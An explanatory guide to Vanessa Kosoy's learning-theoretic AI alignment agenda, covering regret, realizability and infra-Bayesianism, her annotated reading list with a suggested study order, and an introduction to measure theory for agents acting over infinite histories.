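# Prerequisite Mathematics and Curricula for Learning-Theoretic Alignment Research

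## What the learning-theoretic agenda studies

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on the values of the people they serve. Vanessa Kosoy first described the programme in 2018 and revised the description in 2023. The programme studies agents that start out ignorant of their world and of what their user wants, and learn about both as they act. Its central question is under which assumptions one can prove that such an agent will do well by its user's values.

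In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) describes the goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She uses "agent" to mean a system, human or machine, that has goals, learns a sophisticated model of the world and uses that model to make plans. She told Will Petillo in an interview that she may want the theory to describe how an AI system could learn values from humans, which would require it to describe humans too.

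Her starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent. AIXI begins with a probability distribution over all computable worlds that favours simple ones, updates it by Bayes' rule, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Much of the agenda consists of fixes for problems with this design. No computer can run AIXI. Its reward depends only on what it observes, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria. It judges a world's simplicity by how easily the agent's own observations can be described, which is not how physicists judge the simplicity of a theory. Finally, AIXI describes an ideal agent but doesn't help us recognize a real, imperfect one and work out what it wants.

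Kosoy argues for theorems by comparing alignment with cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure replaces a long chain of plausible steps, any of which might hide an error, with a list of assumptions that people can check one at a time, though it does not stop somebody from using a birthday as a password. She also doubts that experiments are enough on their own, because without a theory researchers cannot tell how far a result carries over to a new domain, a larger scale or a different algorithm. A theory also helps people who never calculate with it, much as understanding heat and entropy helps an engine designer reason about engines.

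*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes Kosoy's approach as "desiderata-first". Kosoy wants to state precise criteria under which any algorithm would be safe, and then look for algorithms that provably meet them. Researchers who take the more popular "algorithms-first" approach start with an algorithm that looks important and try to make it safe. Shallow Review's *Theory*, an outside survey of alignment research, also lists formal desiderata for a training setup as an end product of the learning-theoretic agenda, along with a definition of what it means for two agents to be aligned.

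### The basic terms

The most important criteria in the agenda are guarantees about learning, and stating them takes only a few definitions. The example throughout is an agent with two coins. At each step it flips either the left or the right coin and gets a reward of 1 if the coin lands heads.

A *history* is the record of everything the agent has done and seen so far, with actions a and observations o in turn:

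h = a₁o₁a₂o₂ … aₜoₜ

An *environment* μ is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation after any history and any new action:

μ(o | h, a)

In the environment μ₁, the left coin gives a reward with probability 0.5 and the right coin with probability 0.6. In μ₂, these probabilities are swapped.

A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of the agent's next action after any history:

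π(a | h)

"Always flip the left coin" and "flip each coin once, then keep flipping the one that gave a reward" are both policies. A policy π and an environment μ together determine the probability of every history, and therefore the expected total reward over n steps, V(π, μ, n).

A *hypothesis class* is the set of environments that the agent considers possible:

H = {μ₁, μ₂}

A *prior* ζ is the weight the agent gives to each member of the class before it has seen anything:

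ζ(μ) ≥ 0 for every μ in H, with the weights summing to 1

If the weights start at one half each, a single payout from the left coin raises the weight of μ₂ only to 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55.

*Regret* is the expected reward that a policy loses against the best policy for the environment it is in. Write V⁺(μ, n) for the most that any policy can expect to earn in μ over n steps. Then

Reg(π, μ, n) = V⁺(μ, n) − V(π, μ, n)

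In μ₁ with 100 flips, the best policy always flips the right coin and has an expected total of 100 × 0.6 = 60. A policy that always flips the left coin has an expected total of 100 × 0.5 = 50, so its expected regret is 10. Actual totals typically differ from these expected values by about 5 either way, and in roughly 9 percent of paired runs the left coin does at least as well as the right one.

In μ₂ the same stubborn policy has no regret, but this doesn't count as learning, because the policy still loses 0.1 per flip in the other environment. A slightly better policy flips each coin once, keeps to whichever paid more, and picks at random after a tie. It settles on the wrong coin with probability 0.45, so in either environment its regret over 100 flips is 0.1 for the trial plus 98 × 0.1 × 0.45 for the remaining flips, or about 4.5. It still loses a fixed amount per flip on average, however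 long the game. That average loss shrinks towards zero if the trial gets longer with the game, say √n flips of each coin in a game of n flips, because both the chance of a wrong choice and the trial's share of the game then shrink towards zero.

That is the idea behind *learnability*. A hypothesis class is learnable if there are policies, one for each length of game, whose regret per step vanishes in every environment of the class:

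Reg(πₙ, μ, n) / n → 0 for every μ in H

The coin class passes, but a class can fail if it contains traps, which are mistakes the agent can never undo. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* acknowledges that neither classical theory nor Kosoy's own has a good account of how to handle traps. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2025 primer, covers the same notions in the conventions of the agenda's newer literature, where agents minimize losses instead of maximizing rewards.

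The guarantee must hold "for every μ in H", which makes it stronger than Bayesian optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes its average reward over the prior, but it can still do terribly in a particular environment. Kosoy wants the stronger guarantee because people live in one universe, not a weighted collection of them. A regret bound also gives the speed of learning. If an AI system is supposed to learn human values, someone has to check that it will see enough evidence to learn them in a practical amount of time.

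*Realizability*, the last of the terms, is the assumption that the true environment ν is one of those the agent considers possible:

ν ∈ H

A Bayesian agent with a countable class also needs to give the truth some weight, ζ(ν) > 0, however small.

### Why the truth falls outside the class

Without realizability, the guarantee above may not cover the environment the agent is in. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how much can go wrong even for an agent that only watches a coin and predicts the next flip. The agent assumes the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives Laplace's rule of succession: after k heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1) / (n + 2).

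If the coin has a fixed bias, the prediction converges to it. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the prediction settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best any member of the class can do. The prediction never settles if the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on, doubling each time. After the first 7 flips, the agent has seen 5 heads and puts the probability of another at 6/9, or two thirds, but the next 8 flips are tails. After 31 flips, it has seen 21 heads and again predicts two thirds, but the next 32 flips are tails. Each run of errors is longer than the one before, however much data the agent has seen.

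An agent that is smaller than its world cannot make its hypothesis class large enough to include an exact model of that world. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must take less computation to run than the agent itself. The real world contains the agent's own hardware and much else, so an exact model of it would need more computation than the agent has. A larger computer does not solve this, because it is also part of the world. Other agents create the difficulty in another form, because if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob is simulating Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Kosoy described the consequence to Daniel Filan, host of the alignment podcast AXRP, in 2021: "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

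A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that learning need not involve simulation. For example, suppose a black box takes a network of points and lines and computes one of two functions, either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another or the size of the largest group with no two joined. Both are infeasible to compute on large networks in general, yet a single query can tell them apart. Given a network of n points with every pair joined, the first function returns n and the second returns 1. The objection is correct, and the reply in the same discussion accepts it but denies that it matters much. Outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains members that are infeasible to evaluate. It seems very unlikely that there is a class that people could actually write down, that an agent could feasibly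 learn, and that also contains an exact description of the universe. No theorem backs this judgement of plausibility, but the objector seems to bear the burden of producing such a class.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Diffractor (the pen name of Alex Appel) and Kosoy, presented infra-Bayesianism as a theory of learning and decision for this case. Hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism are credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions, so an agent can make definite predictions about the parts of the world it can model and leave the rest open.

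### The mathematics involved

Five fields supply the tools, and each answers a different question about the agents just described.

| Field | Question it answers for the agenda |
|---|---|
| Measure theory | What does it mean to give probabilities to histories that never end? |
| Convex and functional analysis | Which sets of distributions can serve as hypotheses, and when does such a set contain a worst case? |
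| Computational learning theory | Which hypothesis classes can a learner learn from examples, and how many examples does it need? |
| Regret bounds | How much reward must an agent lose while it learns by acting? |
| Algorithmic information theory | What makes one hypothesis simpler than another? |

### Whether such theory helps

One can accept all of this and still doubt that it bears on present AI systems, which are deep neural networks. Kosoy's programme does not focus on deep learning because nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of why these networks work, a point she made to Petillo. There are proofs that, in some situations, one neural network cannot feasibly learn what another computes, yet networks keep succeeding on real problems. Presumably the real world has some structure that suits them, but no one can yet describe it mathematically, and the solid results concern networks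 of two or three layers or rest on other simplifications.

The agenda's provable results are far from practical systems. In her survey, Kosoy lists the cases in which an agent can get close to Bayesian optimality in reasonable computing time. These are mostly small Markov decision processes, environments whose next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and they must contain no irreversible steps. She grants that such models are too simple to describe the real world, and a regret bound for one of them implies nothing about a language model.

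There may also be too little time to develop the theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Kosoy's work, spent most of its existence looking for such foundational theory. It has since turned to public outreach and policy because its people believe that dangerous AI will arrive before the theory is ready.

Kosoy argues that an aligned AI must be strong enough to protect people from dangerous ones, which is harder than building a harmless AI, since a program that does nothing is harmless. Such protection requires planning far beyond anything in a language model's training data, and she thinks experience with present systems is a poor guide to whether good behaviour would persist there. She adds that today's algorithms may not be the ones that eventually matter, and that laws to slow AI down only provide more time, which someone must then use. *The Learning-Theoretic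 Agenda* also makes a more general argument about any aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands. If an AI system lacks that aspect, it is probably too weak to protect anyone; if it has it, the designers have failed to account for something important and have probably missed their target.

The argument depends on alignment being a small target, which many researchers who work by trial and error would dispute. If the premise is true, the argument is a good reason to want a finished theory, but it is not evidence that the unfinished theory constrains any system now in use. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that most of the work still lay ahead and that she found it much harder to say whether a solution would come in time.

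*Learning Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a case for learning theory that is closer to current practice. It calls for work on how training shapes generalization, because a model can do well on its training objective and then act unsafely in a different setting. This supports studying learning theory more than it supports Kosoy's choice of idealized agents. One of her current projects would connect the two if it succeeds. It is a theory of how learners exploit the fact that real-world regularities are built from parts, and she hopes it may explain why deep learning generalizes at all.

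### Who works on it

The project belongs to CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which Kosoy leads. Her May 2026 profile also listed her as director of AI research at ALTER, an Israeli non-profit that works mainly on AI policy, and as a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, where her alignment research is also her thesis research. ALTER (2026) reported mid-year that CORAL's work is now substantively separate from its own, though ALTER still provides some administrative support and pays Kosoy's salary. Grants from AISI, Open Philanthropy and the British research agency ARIA fund the group until about the end of 2027.

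The group is very small. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated appeal for money to hire a third researcher, lists the team as Kosoy and Appel and the past year's spending as about $400,000. The appeal raised nothing. But the group publishes in the mainstream of the field. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the most general known theory of regret bounds to the infra-Bayesian setting, and Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* is listed in the *Conference Program* of COLT 2026, the annual Conference on Learning Theory.

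According to a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, there are still more open problems ready to be worked on than people able to work on them, and a shortage of competent researchers is the bottleneck.

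## What the reading list contains and how its parts depend on each other

Kosoy used to send newcomers a self-study list privately. As requests grew, she posted it on the forum LessWrong in November 2023 as *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*. She had held off until then out of perfectionism, but decided it was better to publish a flawed list than to wait for a perfect one. She warned that many entries might not be the best sources on their topics and that she had not read all of them cover to cover, and she asked readers to suggest improvements.

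When the list came up in LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2023, Kosoy commented that she wasn't sure why anyone thought it belonged there. She wrote that she kept it more or less up to date and still used it with her scholars at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. In October 2025, she recommended it again in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* as a companion to the recordings of an online course.

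### The four parts

The general mathematics part covers theoretical computer science, functional analysis, probability, information theory, game theory and category theory. The AI theory part covers Markov decision processes, statistical learning, bandits (problems like the two-coin game, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs), Hutter's AIXI and the theory of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning entries are mostly research papers.

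The part on agent foundations begins with two works from outside the agenda. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* covers how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, and Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* covers agents that are part of the world they reason about. Kosoy's own programme follows, including infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning and a recorded talk on metacognitive agents. The bonus material includes Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction*, two earlier papers by Kosoy (one of them with Appel), and Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

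Anyone searching for the books needs a few corrections to the list. The book Kosoy calls "Machine Learning: From Theory to Algorithms" is *Understanding Machine Learning: From Theory to Algorithms*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. *Lambda-Calculus and Combinators* is by both Roger Hindley and Jonathan Seldin. *Probability: Theory and Examples* is by Rick Durrett, with two t's, and *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is by Stuart Russell, with two l's, and Peter Norvig.

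For most of the books Kosoy flags particular chapters, which cuts the reading considerably.

| Book | Flagged chapters | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Goldreich, *Computational Complexity: A Conceptual Perspective* | 1, 2, 5, 10 | Preliminaries, P and NP, memory limits, approximate and average-case problems |
| Comon and others, *Tree Automata Techniques and Applications* | 1 | Finite automata that read trees |
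| Kreyszig, *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* | 1–4 | Metric, normed and inner product spaces, and the main theorems about them |
| Durrett, *Probability: Theory and Examples* | 4–6 | Martingales, Markov chains and a third topic that depends on the edition |
| Cover and Thomas, *Elements of Information Theory* | 2 | Entropy, relative entropy, mutual information |
| Mac Lane, *Categories for the Working Mathematician* | I, III, IV, VI | Functors, limits, adjoints, monads |
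| Feinberg and Shwartz (editors), *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* | 1–3 | Finite models and the criteria for an optimal policy |
| Russell and Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* | 17 | Sequential decisions |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Understanding Machine Learning* | Part I, 21 | Learning from examples, online learning |
| Kearns and Vazirani, *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* | 8 | Learning automata by experiment |
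| Lattimore and Szepesvári, *Bandit Algorithms* | Parts II, III, V, VIII | Stochastic, adversarial and linear bandits, and extensions beyond bandits |
| Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* | 7 | Prediction and repeated games |

Five books have no flagged chapters: Hindley and Seldin, Karlin and Peres's *Game Theory, Alive*, Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Watanabe, and Agarwal and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, which Kosoy lists as a work in progress. Kosoy offers a paper Hutter wrote in 2000 as an alternative to *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and a survey by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (especially sections 1, 2 and 5) as an alternative or complement to *Bandit Algorithms*.

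Kosoy gives no edition for Durrett, and his chapter numbers have changed. In the fourth edition, chapter 5 covers martingales (random sequences whose expected next value is always the present one, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game) and chapter 6 covers Markov chains. Chapter 4 covers random walks, according to *Theory of Probability Notes*, a set of notes for an oral exam on the book. The fifth edition seems to have moved everything from martingales onwards one chapter earlier. The bookseller AbeBooks's description puts a result of Itô's from the theory of Brownian motion in chapter 7, which leaves chapters 4 to 6 for martingales, Markov chains and ergodic theorems. Kosoy's numbers therefore work with either edition, but it's safer to find the chapters on martingales and Markov chains by topic.

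### Why lambda calculus, automata and categories

The list includes lambda calculus, which a mathematician might not expect alongside probability and functional analysis. It is there because Kosoy wants agents to learn about computations as well as the outside world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes metacognitive agents, which can act in the world and also run any program and observe its output. Such an agent can treat a program's output as another thing to learn.

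An agent needs a notation for programs to express beliefs about them, and lambda calculus is a very simple one. With numbers added, the term λx. x + 1 stands for the function that adds 1 to its input, and applying it to 2 gives a term that reduces to 3. Two terms are equivalent if the rules of the calculus can convert one into the other. No program can decide equivalence for every pair of terms, so an agent that cares about equivalence has to hold uncertain beliefs about it and improve them by running programs.

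The agent also needs hypotheses about how programs behave, and tree automata can supply them. An ordinary finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of finitely many states it is in. A program is more naturally a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs at the leaves. A bottom-up tree automaton gives each leaf a state, then computes each branching point's state from the states just below it. For example, an automaton with states 0 and 1 can evaluate logical expressions built from 0, 1, AND and OR. In (1 AND 0) OR 1, the AND gets state 0 and the OR at the top gets state 1. The automaton has two rules for leaves and four each for AND and OR, and these ten rules determine the result for every such expression, however long.

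Automata are also among the few rich hypothesis classes that a learner can identify efficiently, provided it can make two kinds of query. It can run the unknown automaton on an input of its choice, and it can propose an automaton and receive a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. Known algorithms find the right automaton after a number of queries polynomial in its size, which is why Kosoy flags chapter 8 of Kearns and Vazirani. A metacognitive agent can make the first kind of query by running a program. It has no one to answer the second kind, but if it keeps predicting outputs from its current hypothesis, every wrong prediction is a counterexample.

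"Polynomial in its size" means polynomial in the number of states, but some simple rules need a huge number of states. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s repeats with period 20 must store the last 20 symbols, which takes at least 2²⁰ states, or more than a million. The same check can be split among 20 small automata, each testing whether every twentieth symbol from a given starting position is the same. Each needs at most 61 states: 20 positions in the cycle times three possible stored values (nothing yet, 0 or 1), plus one state for failure. All 20 together need at most 1,220.

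*Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) builds on this gap between the number of states and the length of a good description. It defines a language for assembling automata from parts and constrains how long the resulting automata take to run. The parts fit together in string diagrams, drawings in which boxes stand for operations and wires carry their inputs and outputs.

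Category theory makes it possible to treat automata as functors, so that the same definitions cover strings, trees and more complicated kinds of program. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for composing arrows that meet end to end. A functor is a map from one category to another that respects composition. The automaton for logical expressions is essentially a functor that sends the type "expression" to the set {0, 1} and the symbol AND to a function from pairs of members of that set to members. It evaluates a long expression by composing such functions.

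Kosoy uses monads, the subject of Mac Lane's chapter VI, to add randomness so that two copies of the same subroutine behave alike. A plain probabilistic tree automaton would treat the copies as independent. Mac Lane introduces monoidal categories, the usual setting for string diagrams, in chapter VII. Kosoy doesn't flag that chapter, but a reader who plans to study string machines should probably add it.

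String machines are one of three candidates in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* for what Kosoy calls a frugal compositional language, a way to build rich models of the world from parts while keeping computation efficient. Ten objects with ten possible states each have ten billion joint states, and both the time to plan in a general Markov decision process and the data needed to learn it grow with the number of states. Another candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds large decision processes by combining parts that do not interact and by stacking processes that run on different time scales. An agent can compute the best policy for the resulting process in time polynomial in the length of its description, however many states it has.

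Infra-Bayesian logic is the remaining candidate. It interprets a predicate such as "is red" as an infradistribution, a generalization of a credal set, rather than as a set of things, as ordinary logic does. One formula can therefore express both logical structure and uncertainty. The version closest to what Kosoy wants is a higher-order logic, in which formulas can also speak about predicates, but its meaning is only partly defined because of technical difficulties. A first-order version is fully defined but seems less natural for describing environments. The list has no logic textbook. Hindley and Seldin's book comes closest, since higher-order logics commonly write their formulas as typed lambda terms.

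### Why game theory

Infra-Bayesian decision-making is a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary opponent, whom Kosoy calls Murphy, picks the worst distribution the agent's hypothesis allows. If two such agents play a zero-sum game, where one's gain is the other's loss, each can treat the other as Murphy. They converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing strategy alone, as long as each has the right model of the game in its hypothesis class and a source of random numbers.

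Other games are harder, and for them the agenda needs more than the definition of an equilibrium. In one 100-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Against an opponent who always defects, always defecting scores 100 points. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, scores 99. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, though switching to tit-for-tat loses only one point. Against tit-for-tat, another tit-for-tat player scores 300 and a constant defector scores 104. If the opponent has even a 1 percent chance of playing tit-for-tat and otherwise always defects, tit-for-tat is the better choice, with an expected score of 101.01 against 100.04.

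Kosoy therefore looks at logit equilibria, in which players choose better strategies more often but not always the best one. A player who can barely tell 99 points from 100 will sometimes play tit-for-tat, which makes tit-for-tat the better reply for the other player. Constant defection is then no longer an equilibrium. She conjectures that something similar holds in repeated games generally when the players use finite-state strategies with enough states. No one has proved this, and she now favours a different approach to games among several agents, infra-Bayesian haggling, which her MATS scholar Hanna Gabor wrote up.

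### What to read first

Someone with an undergraduate degree in mathematics can start several of the books immediately. Kreyszig begins with metric spaces and needs little beyond linear algebra and basic analysis. Part I of *Understanding Machine Learning*, Cover and Thomas's chapter 2, Russell and Norvig's chapter 17 and most of Karlin and Peres need only elementary probability. *Embedded Agency* is mainly prose. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is also worth reading early, skipping the formulas, because it connects each tool to a problem, and again later for the open questions.

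Kosoy's arrangement is by subject. For a reader who wants to reach the agenda's papers on infra-Bayesian learning, the following order makes more sense:

1. Part I of *Understanding Machine Learning* and Russell and Norvig's chapter 17, for what it means to learn and what it means to plan.
2. Kreyszig's chapters 1, 2 and 4, alongside Durrett's opening chapter on measure theory and then his chapters on martingales and Markov chains. Kreyszig's chapter 3, on Hilbert spaces, can probably wait.
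3. Chapter 21 of *Understanding Machine Learning*, then the flagged parts of *Bandit Algorithms*. Part I of the latter is not flagged but reviews the probability that the rest of the book uses.
4. The *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, followed by the 2010 paper of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, which applies ideas from bandits to Markov decision processes.
5. Foster, Golowich and Han's 2023 paper on the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how hard a class of decision problems is to learn. Cover and Thomas's chapter 2 is useful preparation.
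6. The infra-Bayesian papers, including Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which carries the decision-estimation theory over to credal sets.

The other reinforcement learning papers branch off after the fourth step. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's regret bound depends on the *diameter* of the environment, the longest expected time to get from one state to another. Fruit and colleagues instead use the *bias span*, which measures how much a good or bad starting state can matter to total reward. Chapter 3 of the *Handbook* covers bias and is best read before their paper. Ronca and De Giacomo's paper concerns decision processes whose hidden state is that of a finite automaton, and it is much easier to read after Kearns and Vazirani.

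Readers more interested in metacognitive agents can postpone most of the bandit theory. They need Goldreich's early chapters, then tree automata and lambda calculus in either order, then Kearns and Vazirani's chapter 8, which assumes the basic model of learning from *Understanding Machine Learning*. Mac Lane is best read after the automata, since his definitions are hard to absorb without examples. Formal computational realism, Kosoy's theory of agents that do not give themselves a special place in the universe, comes last for all readers because it builds on both infra-Bayesianism and metacognitive agents.

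Readers need to know Markov decision processes and some computability theory before Hutter's book, and should read Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* after it. Watanabe's book can be read last, since it supports work on deep learning theory, which Kosoy regards as relevant but does not prioritize. This is partly because the field already gets plenty of academic attention and partly because breakthroughs there might make AI systems more capable.

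### What the list leaves out

Kosoy's list has no recommended order, selected exercises or time estimates. Most of the textbooks have exercises, but a reader working alone must guess which ones test what the agenda needs. A reader could easily spend months on Goldreich, the first entry, before discovering that the regret-bound papers hardly use it.

The list has no book devoted to measure theory. Durrett's first chapter covers it, but the chapters Kosoy flags start at chapter 4, presumably because she expects readers to know the earlier material. The list also lacks a text on convex analysis, which matters more because hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism are convex sets. Appel and Kosoy move between such a set and a function that gives worst-case expected values. The general tool for this is Legendre–Fenchel duality, a standard topic in convex analysis that the chapters flagged in Kreyszig do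 not teach.

The agenda has also moved into new fields since 2023. In April 2026 Kosoy announced *Stringological sequence prediction I*, the first of a planned series of papers on learners that exploit compositional patterns. It gives efficient algorithms that make few mistakes on any sequence that a short "straight-line program" can produce. Such a program is a list of rules, each of which writes a symbol or joins strings made by earlier rules. For example, 23 rules can produce over two million symbols: two rules write 0 and 1, one joins them into 01, and twenty each double the previous string. The results cover only deterministic sequences so far. They rely on stringology, the study of algorithms on strings, and the related field of combinatorics on words. The reading list has no entry for either.

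### Starting from school mathematics

The list is far too advanced for someone with only school mathematics. Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint's *Announcement*, from January 2025, invited people at the level of a university mathematics major to an online learning theory course. A reader with only school mathematics asked in the comments for easier books that would help them understand the sample questions, some of which went well beyond the course. Kosoy suggested Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*, Jaynes's *Probability Theory* and Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*, but wasn't sure these were the best choices.

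Halmos teaches the language of sets and functions that the other books use. Two people who worked through it for MIRI's reading list disagree somewhat about its difficulty. *Book Review: Naïve Set Theory* describes its roughly 100 pages as dense but not difficult. David's *Book Review: Naive Set Theory* calls it a good book but too terse to recommend as a starting point. A beginner who gets stuck could reasonably switch to a gentler introduction to proofs. The chapters on functions, countable sets and Zorn's lemma are the most important, since measure theory uses countability throughout and Kreyszig uses Zorn's lemma in chapter 4. Readers can leave the arithmetic of infinite numbers for later.

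Sipser is the best preparation for Goldreich, tree automata, and Kearns and Vazirani because he covers finite automata, the limits of computation, and the classes P and NP. Jaynes explains Bayesian reasoning at length and uses calculus freely, but largely avoids measure theory.

None of the three teaches linear algebra or real analysis, the rigorous theory of limits and continuity. Kreyszig and Durrett both assume these subjects, so a reader coming from school would need to read a textbook on each before starting the main list.

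## Measure theory and probability

Elementary probability is enough for an agent that acts a fixed number of times. The two-coin agent has 4ⁿ possible histories after n flips, so the probability of any event is a finite sum over histories. But many of the agenda's claims are about agents that act forever. For example, "the agent never rules out the true environment" is a claim about infinite histories, which *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls *destinies*.

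Infinite histories are uncountable, meaning that no list can contain them all. This is true even of the histories in which the agent always flips the left coin. If someone numbered these 1, 2, 3 and so on, we could construct another such history whose nth flip is the opposite of the nth flip in history n. It would differ from every history on the list, so the list would be incomplete.

Single infinite histories also have no useful probabilities. If the agent always flips the right coin in μ₁, the most likely history of n flips is all heads, with probability 0.6ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Every infinite history therefore has probability zero, although one of them must occur. Measure theory avoids this problem by assigning probabilities to sets of histories.

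### Events, measures and kernels

The simplest such sets are *cylinders*. The cylinder of a finite history h contains every infinite history that begins with h.

A *sigma-algebra* is a collection of sets that contains the whole space, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any sequence of its members. The events for an agent are the members of the smallest sigma-algebra that contains all the cylinders. One such event is "the agent flips the left coin infinitely often". This means that for every n there is a left flip after step n, so the event is a countable intersection of countable unions of cylinders.

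A *probability measure* P gives every event a number from 0 to 1, gives the whole space 1, and is countably additive:

P(E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ …) = P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … for events that do not overlap

Consequently, if each event in a sequence contains the next, their probabilities converge to the probability that all of the events occur. If an agent always flips the right coin in μ₁, the probability that it sees no heads in the first n flips is 0.4ⁿ. This converges to 0 as n grows, so the probability that it never sees heads is 0.

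One cannot always count every set of histories as an event. For a fair coin, swapping heads and tails on any single flip should leave all probabilities unchanged. Given the axiom of choice, no countably additive probability measure on all sets of infinite heads-and-tails sequences has this property.

A *Markov kernel* from X to Y assigns a probability measure on Y to each point x of X, such that the probability of any fixed event in Y is a measurable function of x (Marion, 2025, *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*). A policy is a kernel from finite histories to actions, and an environment is a kernel from pairs of a history and an action to observations. The measurability condition holds automatically when there are only countably many finite histories, but it needs checking when observations are real numbers, such as sensor readings.

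### One measure from a policy and an environment

A policy and an environment only give probabilities for the next step. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem shows that these step-by-step probabilities determine a single measure on infinite histories.

1. Combine the policy and the environment into one kernel, which gives the probability of the next action and observation together: κ(ao | h) = π(a | h) · μ(o | h, a).
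2. Multiply these probabilities along a finite history. For example, suppose the agent flips left, then right, then keeps to whichever coin paid. In μ₁, the history "left heads, right tails, left heads" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.
3. Give each cylinder the probability of its opening history. The assignment is consistent because the probabilities of all one-step continuations of h add up to the probability of h.
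4. Check countable additivity. It is enough to show that if events that each depend on finitely many steps shrink to nothing, their probabilities go to zero.
5. Extend the probabilities from cylinders to the whole sigma-algebra with Carathéodory's extension theorem. Only one extension exists.

Most of the work is in checking countable additivity, which Marion proves by contradiction. Suppose a sequence of events shrinks to the empty set, but their probabilities all stay above some ε > 0. Then there must be a first action and observation after which every event still has conditional probability at least ε, since otherwise the conditional probabilities of some event would average less than ε. The same reasoning gives a second action and observation, then a third, and so on. The resulting infinite history belongs to every event, which contradicts the assumption that the events shrink to the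 empty set.

The theorem places no restrictions on the spaces involved. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out two special cases. Kernels that ignore the past give a sequence of independent draws, and kernels that depend only on the current state give a Markov chain. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) applies the theorem to an optimization algorithm that chooses a query and then receives a random response. A policy interacting with an environment has the same mathematical structure.

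### Expected values and limits

With a measure on infinite histories, one can define the expected total reward over infinitely many steps. The total has to be finite, so Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies the reward at step n by (1 − γ)γⁿ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, all the rewards after the first 500 steps add at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the total.

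Proofs about such agents often exchange limits and expected values, usually by using the *dominated convergence theorem*. Under this theorem, if a sequence of functions converges at every point, and a single function with finite expected value bounds all their absolute values, then their expected values converge to the expected value of the limit.

The *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* uses the dominated convergence theorem to show that if a countable class of environments is learnable, then Bayes-optimal policies learn it for any prior that gives every environment nonzero weight. Suppose instead that these policies had regret of at least ε in some environment μ for values of γ arbitrarily close to 1. At those values, their average regret over the prior would be at least ζ(μ) · ε, where ζ(μ) is the prior weight of μ. But because the class is learnable, some other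 policies have regret that goes to zero in each environment as γ goes to 1. Regret is at most 1, so the prior weights bound the terms of the average, and by dominated convergence the average regret of these other policies also goes to zero. For some γ close to 1, it would therefore be lower than that of the Bayes-optimal policies, which is impossible because Bayes-optimal policies minimize average regret.

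The same page contains a small error that a reader with this background can fix. The proof that randomizing never helps treats a randomized policy as a mixture of countably many deterministic ones. But a policy that flips a fair coin for every action needs uncountably many, since a deterministic policy makes a separate choice after each of infinitely many possible histories. The proof works if an integral over deterministic policies replaces the sum. The required measure chooses an action independently for each finite history, and it exists by the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem.

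A sequence of probability measures Pₖ *converges weakly* to P if, for every bounded continuous function f, the expected value of f under Pₖ converges to its expected value under P. When there are finitely many actions and observations, this means that the probability of every finite history under Pₖ converges to its probability under P.

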